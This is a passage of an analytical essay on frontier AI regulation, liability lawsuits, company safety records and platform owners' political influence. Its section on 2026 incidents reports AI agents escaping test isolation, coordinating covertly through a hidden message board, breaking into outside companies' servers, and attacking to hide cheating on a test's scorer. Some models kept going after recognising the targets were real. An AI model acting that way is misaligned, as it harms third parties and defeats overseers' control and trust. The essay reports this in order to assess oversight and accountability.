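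Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, while farmers wanted to drive heavy trucks. He found that states with more trucks on farms tended to allow heavier ones. States where railways carried freight over long distances also tended to allow heavier trucks, which were less of a threat to railways on those routes. The limits followed the strength of the interested parties, as he had predicted.

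A Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial in the Times Leader applies the same idea to AI, arguing that industry-approved controls would keep today's leading companies ahead almost permanently and might also protect them from lawsuits. Some evidence supports this argument. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver along with regulation, and an agreed speed limit would restrict output much as a cartel does. According to CNA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials have said that AI companies asked for liability shields, but they did not name the companies. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

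But the laws that leading developers have accepted do little to keep newcomers out. Most of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws start at $500 million in yearly revenue, so they fall on the leading developers rather than on start-ups. A licence that every newcomer needed would fit Stigler's theory much better. Any evidence that the industry captured these laws is in their small fines and in the freedom they give developers to set their own standards.

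The theory also applies to companies that oppose regulation. Nvidia gains from rapid growth, and Meta, whose models do not lead the rankings, could lose from a rule that kept companies in their current positions. Since self-interest can explain both sides, it is more useful to ask whether a particular bill blocks competitors or reduces the companies' liability. Industry influence can also affect courts, because legislatures write much of the law that courts apply. In 1957, for example, the American nuclear industry obtained a legal cap on its liability for accidents.

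### How negligence and product liability would apply

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In a negligence suit over the attack, a court would ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen an escape and whether better isolation would have been worth its cost.

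OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing that other laboratories took the same risks. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tug companies supplied them. The Cato Institute suggests that the September accord could become the industry standard that courts apply, and that its audits would help courts distinguish negligence from accident. Under the tugboat ruling, however, a court could demand more than the accord does.

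The law also limits who can collect damages. Hugging Face could seek the cost of repairing its systems, but a business that only lost sales because it depended on Hugging Face probably could not recover that loss, since negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

Under product liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the injury. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The family of someone harmed after months of conversation with a chatbot could argue that the developer should have designed it to end such conversations and direct the user to help. A missing warning can also be a defect.

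American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the parties later settled. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. Regulating only products would therefore not cover the incident that Huang and Klein discussed at length.

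### The lawsuits of 2026

US state attorneys general have brought the largest cases, mostly against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). The state had opened a criminal investigation in April over advice ChatGPT gave the suspect in a university shooting.

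Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. They accuse it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. They want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and they want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection law, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

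California's suit of November 16 is the most relevant to frontier safety because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. In its complaint, the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state wants a judge to order safer practices and make OpenAI hand over profits from its risky practices. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and says it has strengthened its safeguards and published an independent report.

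Oregon sued OpenAI the next day for at least $2.035 billion. The state calculated that figure from the number of Oregon children who use or could use ChatGPT, rather than by adding up individual injuries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

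Public Citizen and other nonprofits went furthest when they sued leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The Russian trade publication Sostav also describes the suit as a demand for a pause, on the grounds that the companies cannot adequately control what they build.

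The suits by governments and nonprofits are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether their main allegations are true. The nuisance claims are especially uncertain. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend public nuisance law to the marketing and sale of a lawful product. California may have a better chance, since it is suing over a cyberattack as well as a product.

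If the plaintiffs win the orders they want, judges will do much of what this camp does not trust regulators to do. A judge in Iowa might have to decide when a self-improving model is "aligned with human values", without a specialist agency's advice. An order would bind OpenAI but not its competitors. Still, the states could sue without waiting for Congress, and California did so less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

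### Harm that damages cannot cover

Liability works best when the company can pay, the victim can prove who caused the harm, and money can make up for it. The first condition failed in the earlier example, where an accident cost $100 billion and the company had only $10 billion. Even Anthropic, which investors value at about $2 trillion, might be unable to pay for that accident. Much of its value consists of profits that investors hope for, and a disaster could wipe them out before any victim collected. Some disasters would cost more than any company is worth. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a pandemic started with an AI's help could be worse.

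Compulsory insurance is the usual proposal for this problem. Suppose the law required the company in the example to carry $50 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly the loss it expected:

- premium without the precaution: 2% × $50 billion = $1 billion
- premium with the precaution: 1% × $50 billion = $500 million

The $200 million precaution now saves $500 million in premiums, so even a company that considers only its own money would take it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the laboratory. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Some insurers want to avoid the risk entirely. Since January 2026, the standard policy forms that many American insurers use have included an optional exclusion for harm from generative AI. Government might have to cover the largest losses, and it would then need its own inspectors to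 stop companies from taking risks at the taxpayer's expense.

Another proposal is to make executives and owners personally liable. Florida and Texas have already named Altman as a defendant. Until the 1930s, shareholders in American national banks could owe up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing their investment, if the bank failed. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president over rats in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined $250. Personal liability particularly suits a controlling owner, who cannot claim that someone else made the decision. It would achieve little if the company could reimburse him or buy insurance for him, so the law would have to forbid both.

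Tracing the harm is easier in the chatbot cases, because the conversations leave a record. It would be much harder if a gang wrote malware with a downloaded model and erased its files, or if several models contributed. If victims can identify the developer only one time in four, the developer faces at most a quarter of the damages it should. Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules of proof. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sue several manufacturers for damages in proportion to each one's market share, since nobody could tell which had made the pills. That made sense because the drugs were practically identical, whereas one AI model may be far more dangerous than another. The EU directive instead lets a court presume causation when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

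Money cannot compensate for some harms, such as deaths or the loss of a fair election. A catastrophe bad enough to destroy the courts would leave nobody to sue, so the threat of damages cannot deter it.

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes an accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose careless testing creates a 10% chance of a $50 million hack and a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, of which the developer could pay only $10 billion. The expected harm that the developer could not pay for is 1% × $90 billion = $900 million. To make the developer bear it, a court would add $900 million ÷ 10% = $9 billion to the damages for the hack.

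That is 180 times the actual harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so American courts probably could not adopt Weil's remedy in full. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, which is as hard for a court as for a regulator.

### What the First Amendment protects

This camp's third argument concerns platforms. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government, not private companies, so it generally protects an owner's choices about what to publish. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts under its own content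 standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A state may not override those choices to achieve a different balance of opinions.

The Court sent both cases back without striking down either law. The lower courts had concentrated on feeds such as Facebook's and had not worked out how the laws affected other services, such as private messages. The Court also left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to what users click on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked separately whether that protection might change if a platform's owners left decisions about posts to an AI. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to treat them as speech at that early stage.

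This is awkward for people who worry about controlling owners. If Elon Musk ordered X to promote posts supporting a candidate, his order would resemble an editor's decision and have a strong claim to protection. A feed that merely predicts clicks might have a weaker claim. But Kagan noted that government can enforce competition law to protect the public's access to many views, so *Moody* does not rule out breaking up a company that owns too much.

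Most rules on safety testing do not regulate what anyone says. A law might, for example, require a developer to check whether its agents can escape a test environment, or to protect its model weights from theft. Courts usually uphold such laws if they serve an important purpose and burden speech only incidentally. A law that dictated how a chatbot describes a candidate would regulate content directly, and the government would have to prove that it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling need.

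Other safety rules could face free speech challenges, some stronger than others. Courts have treated encryption code as speech, so a developer could challenge a ban on publishing model weights. Companies can also object to compulsory reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to report whether a model can break into a network is easier to defend because it concerns a fact that others can test. Even a rule against giving out instructions for a biological weapon would restrict text based on its content, though the government would have an unusually strong reason for it. A compulsory test for political bias would be much harder to defend because officials would first have to define a balanced answer.

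## Do companies neglect safety when no one can overrule the owner?

If unchecked owners cause poor safety, the companies they control should have worse safety records than the others. The five leading American companies differ enough in who controls them for a rough comparison. Two regular indices cover all five, and three of the companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

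### How the five companies score

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale technological risks. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers on nine companies and sorted them into 37 indicators under six subjects. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the subjects they knew, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

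| Company | Who has the final say | Overall | Risk testing | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and seven founders | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Foundation | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google | Two founders together | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
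| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Elon Musk | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |

The order matches what critics of unchecked owners would predict. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match would be unlikely if ownership and safety were unrelated. But deciding that OpenAI's chief executive is less constrained than Anthropic's requires some judgement, and the match did not hold in the previous edition, in winter 2025, when xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Meta then rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F, although neither had changed hands in a way that reduced its owner's control.

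The index's safety score also partly reflects ownership, because its governance grade covers a company's legal structure. The other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. The companies rank in the same order with or without the governance grade, so the pattern does not depend on it.

A bigger problem is that the experts relied mainly on what companies chose to publish and could not verify it, so they could hardly tell a careless company from a secretive one. xAI did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position as much as safety.

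The French company Mistral came last, with 0.33. It objected that the method does not suit developers of downloadable models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's three founders share ownership with outside investors, including the chip-machine maker ASML, so a company can evidently get a failing grade without an owner like Musk.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers asked new questions and added new companies. xAI scored 14, among the lowest marks in the index's history. It disclosed nothing about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them, according to Stanford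 HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. That is compatible with blaming the owner, but customers may matter too. The index also finds that companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, while Meta and xAI reach many of their users through their own social networks.

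This index has its own limits. It gives credit for disclosing environmental impact, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, and it scored models that the companies have since replaced, such as Grok 3 and Claude 4. Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, but the researchers had to compile those for Anthropic and xAI.

### Promises that depend on competitors

All five companies publish a safety framework. In its original framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's framework is still the most detailed of the five. It names an official responsible for carrying it out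 and provides for outsiders to check compliance and review the company's risk reports.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders make that judgement and can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

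Google's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. But the reviewers thought Google had effectively dropped its earlier commitment to pause, and they could not tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Meta has also weakened its commitment to pause. Its framework describes threats, including loss of control, in more detail than before, but does not disclose the thresholds or give the board power over releases. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded in April that its safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels". Outsiders cannot check that conclusion without knowing what Meta considers acceptable.

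xAI's framework contains some thresholds, but it names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses one, so the reviewers considered the thresholds effectively non-binding.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are controlled in four different ways, yet all four weakened the same promise. This suggests that competition played a part, since the companies have the same competitors but different owners. Their safety reporting also slipped in similar ways in 2025. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google published its longer safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro months after releasing the model, Meta published only a brief one for Llama 4, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

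Clauses that refer to competitors also let one careless company lower standards at others. Suppose each of five companies, left to itself, has a 90% chance of keeping a costly safeguard. If each keeps it only as long as all the others do, the chance that the safeguard survives anywhere falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real clauses are less automatic, since OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust. Still, if an owner who answers to nobody drops a safeguard first, he could weaken safety at companies he does not own.

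### Models that broke into other companies

The 2026 incidents give a closer view of how these companies behave, because two of them published detailed accounts.

| Company | When its models entered outside systems | When the company realised | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | From July 11 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
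| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | August | In a later report |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | August 5, after a press report |

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed several warnings. Its agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but on May 12 one left a note for others in a shared store of software packages, and on May 26 one reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the agents' message board on June 27, and on-call staff decided the test did not have to stop.

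In early July the agents' traffic knocked the software store offline. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The managers handling the outage did not know about the message board. By July 8 the agents had made a new one, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that its servers had been attacked. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI learned only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

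METR and another research group, Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which some 700 joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test without solving it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could hide their cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. In an earlier training run, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some agents for breaking into their testing software.

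OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. That period covers most of the agents' behaviour but not the May and June decisions that matter most for judging whether people were negligent. The public has OpenAI's own account of those decisions.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that runs such tests, had left the connection open.

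The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, took credentials, reached a database and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after wrongly dismissing its suspicion that it was on the real internet. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

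According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, after Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company and changed its internal systems, also through a connection that Irregular had left open. The Information first reported the breach (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*), and Meta then confirmed it. According to the Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network*, Meta said that Irregular had told it immediately and that a full explanation would follow. Meta did not say when the breach happened. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for a time-stamped account by September 7 and the name of whoever is authorized to approve tests with reduced safeguards.

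Such an accident can clearly happen without a controlling owner. According to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Irregular was involved at Anthropic and Meta, and also in a separate OpenAI incident. All three developers ran capable models with reduced safeguards and relied on isolation that nobody had checked well enough. At OpenAI, the staff on call made the key decision on June 27. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but that power is little use against a danger that no one senior has been told about.

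The companies differed more in what they did afterwards. Anthropic looked for incidents that the victims had not noticed and announced them itself, while Meta confirmed its incident only after a journalist had reported it. This would fit with unchecked owners being less open, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, which OpenAI did after the victim had announced the attack. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have reported a comparable incident, which may be because they isolate their models better or because they searched less thoroughly. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalise those that search most thoroughly.

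### What Meta knew about children

Unlike those accounts, court records about Meta's social networks describe an owner overruling his staff on safety. According to a complaint by the Massachusetts attorney general, Instagram staff proposed in 2019 to ban image filters that imitate plastic surgery, after experts warned of harm to young users. Several senior executives supported the ban, but Zuckerberg rejected it in April 2020, saying that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. One executive wrote to him that she thought it was the wrong decision given the risks.

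Meta's researchers reported in a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. After the Wall Street Journal published the slide in 2021, Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. In another internal survey, about one in eight users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who was then a consultant at the company, sent that result to Zuckerberg in October 2021. He later told the Senate that Zuckerberg did not reply.

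A court filing that became public in November 2025 described a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed because participants may have expected to feel better. By August 2026 a New Mexico court had ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how its platforms operate, according to the OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026).

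The filter decision is the closest public example of what critics of controlling owners have in mind. Executives objected on safety grounds, Zuckerberg overruled them, and nobody could overrule him. But the evidence comes from documents that plaintiffs selected, and it concerns a social network in 2020 rather than a frontier model. A chief executive without Zuckerberg's votes might have made the same decision with most shareholders' approval.

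### When control protects safety

Zuckerberg has also used his position to spend more on safety than investors might have wanted. In November 2017, after the discovery of Russian influence operations on Facebook, he told investors that new spending on security would significantly reduce profits. The company doubled its safety and security staff to 20,000 in the following year. In July 2018, it forecast slower growth and higher costs, partly because of this work, and its shares lost about $119 billion in value in a day. Zuckerberg's job was safe and the spending continued. At a company with one vote per share, a fall of that size could have brought in activist investors demanding cuts.

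Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after its leaders refused a demand for unrestricted use of Claude because they were concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The company still did other military work, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised.

Studies of pollution provide much larger samples. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (2010), by the management scholar Pascual Berrone and colleagues, compared 194 American companies and found that family-controlled ones polluted less than others, especially close to home. The finance researchers Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster reported in 2020 that independent private companies were less likely to pollute and incur environmental penalties than comparable public ones, but that private companies backed by investment funds did no better than public ones. Both results suggest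 that an owner shielded from outside investors can be more careful. But a family that cares about pollution in its own town may still be indifferent to a risk spread over the whole world, which is the kind frontier AI creates.

### Competition, money and difficulty

Competition explains the weakened promises well. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the laboratories were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". He had seen two of the structures meant to restrain a chief executive and thought neither was slowing the race enough. But competition cannot easily explain why xAI scores so much lower than Anthropic, since both face it.

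Dependence on outside money may also lead companies to neglect safety. Anthropic has more than $400 billion in commitments over ten years that it cannot cancel, an average of about $10 billion a quarter. It would still owe that money if it stopped training for three months, although it could use some of the computers to serve customers. Google and Meta can pay for more of their AI work out of advertising. If dependence on investors and suppliers were the main cause of neglect, Anthropic and OpenAI should have the worst records of the five companies, but they have the best scores. Financial pressure may still explain why even they gave up the promise to pause.

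Even the best grades may be low because nobody knows how to do better. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, whatever its form of control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said in September that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This does not excuse the test incidents, many of whose causes were ordinary. Anthropic itself says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped, and neither required a scientific breakthrough.

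Most plausibly, competition and technical difficulty keep safety standards low across the industry, while the people in charge influence how far each company falls below what is possible. A company whose owner no one can overrule depends more on that person's judgement. That judgement can lead to choices as different as Zuckerberg's decision on filters and his spending on security, both of which he made with the same voting control.

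### Evidence that could settle it

Five companies are too few to separate these causes, because they differ in many other ways. Anthropic is younger than Google, sells to different customers and attracts different staff. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, then designed a structure to restrain themselves. Their values might explain both the structure and the safety record, in which case imposing the same structure on Musk would not produce the same results.

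Records of safety objections inside each company would be far more informative than another set of grades. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the records to cover the small decisions before a release, such as which incidents a company classes as minor, and to name anyone who overrides a warning. An entry for June 27 at OpenAI would have shown who let the test continue and what they knew. An investigator could also judge a decision by the information available at the time, so a reasonable choice that turned out badly would not count as neglect.

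Even a few dozen objections per company could reveal a large difference in how often executives overrule them. Suppose two companies each record 40 serious objections, and executives overrule 20 (50%) at the company with a controlling owner and 10 (25%) at the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. Researchers would have to check that the objections were equally serious, which would be difficult if each company wrote its own records.

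Any comparison of companies by their recorded staff objections would also have to account for employees who stay silent because they think objecting is pointless or dangerous. Otherwise, the worst company could seem the safest. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Its reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. Confidential staff surveys could show how many people had kept a concern to themselves.

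Another test would be to compare how a company treated objections before and after its founder lost his special votes, provided its staff, products and competitors stayed much the same. Such changes of control are rare, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg has to give up his votes by any fixed date.

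## Can owners steer what the public and its representatives decide?

If nobody inside SpaceX or Meta can overrule the owner, the remaining check is voters and legislators, who get part of their information from the platforms these owners run. The worry is that a platform can change political opinions, that owners use theirs to do so on purpose, and that this shields their companies from safety rules. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, though people often treat proof of one as proof of all three.

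### Seven weeks on X's feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that a feed can change people's opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study. Some got the "For you" feed, in which X's algorithm selects and orders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. The others got a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. X had no part in the research.

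Before the study, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed, and half of them switched to the algorithmic feed during the study. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and half of them switched to the chronological one.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
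| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Switching it off produced no opposite shift, though the group switched off was large enough to detect one of the same size. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

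Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11% and 27%. People who switched the algorithm on also began following conservative activists. Someone who later switches it off still follows those accounts and sees their posts in the chronological feed, which could explain why switching it off had no effect. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm, for reasons the survey did not measure.

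The effect of switching on is therefore based on about a quarter of the sample, and it seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The researchers measured opinions, not votes. The experiment also ended before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, and X has changed its algorithm since.

### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier research had found no such effect. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

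This is less reassuring than it looks, because the academics only switched the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. Testing the effect of switching it on would be difficult on Facebook, where an algorithm has ordered almost everyone's feed for more than a decade. Other researchers pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. That could have made the two feeds more alike than usual.

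Both studies tested feeds that the companies had already built, and a feed designed to persuade might have a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues describe a separate experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in users' feeds. This changed how users felt about the opposing party.

### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people changed minds about British policy questions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI models moved participants by about 14 points, the debaters by 8 and the canvassers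 by 7. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity.

The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. However, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

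Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had access to the same models, developers could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Developers also control the training, and in an earlier experiment, extra training for persuasion made chatbots up to 51% more convincing (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*). But an owner's reputation for interference is a poor guide to how persuasive his chatbot is. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least.

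People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a manipulative owner might try. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, though a chatbot's owner cannot make users talk about economic policy. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

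A small effect can still matter if an owner applies it to everyone at once. Suppose 30% of voters regularly use one company's chatbot, and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other:

- share of all voters who switch: 30% × 1% = 0.3%
- change in the winning margin: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 percentage points

Joe Biden won Georgia and Arizona by less than that in 2020. But votes for president are probably harder to change than opinions about one economic policy, and few elections are so close. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, yet there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments.

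### Has Musk tilted X on purpose?

A feed can favour one side without anyone intending it. In an experiment on about two million users, Twitter researchers and outside academics found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Twitter published the result in 2021, a year before Musk bought the company, so he cannot have caused that tilt.

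There is better evidence that Musk's company promoted his posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) analysed feeds that other researchers had collected from Twitter users in February 2023. In a politically balanced group of 376 people, Musk's posts appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the algorithmic ones. Posts from President Biden's official account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones.

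That same month, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's posts artificially, which he denied. In the feeds they had collected for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) found that the algorithm amplified Musk far more than any other account. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) dates an abnormal jump in views of his posts to February 13 to 16. Biden's posts had no such jump. The jump fits Platformer's report, but an owner promoting his own posts is different from one promoting a party or blocking a law.

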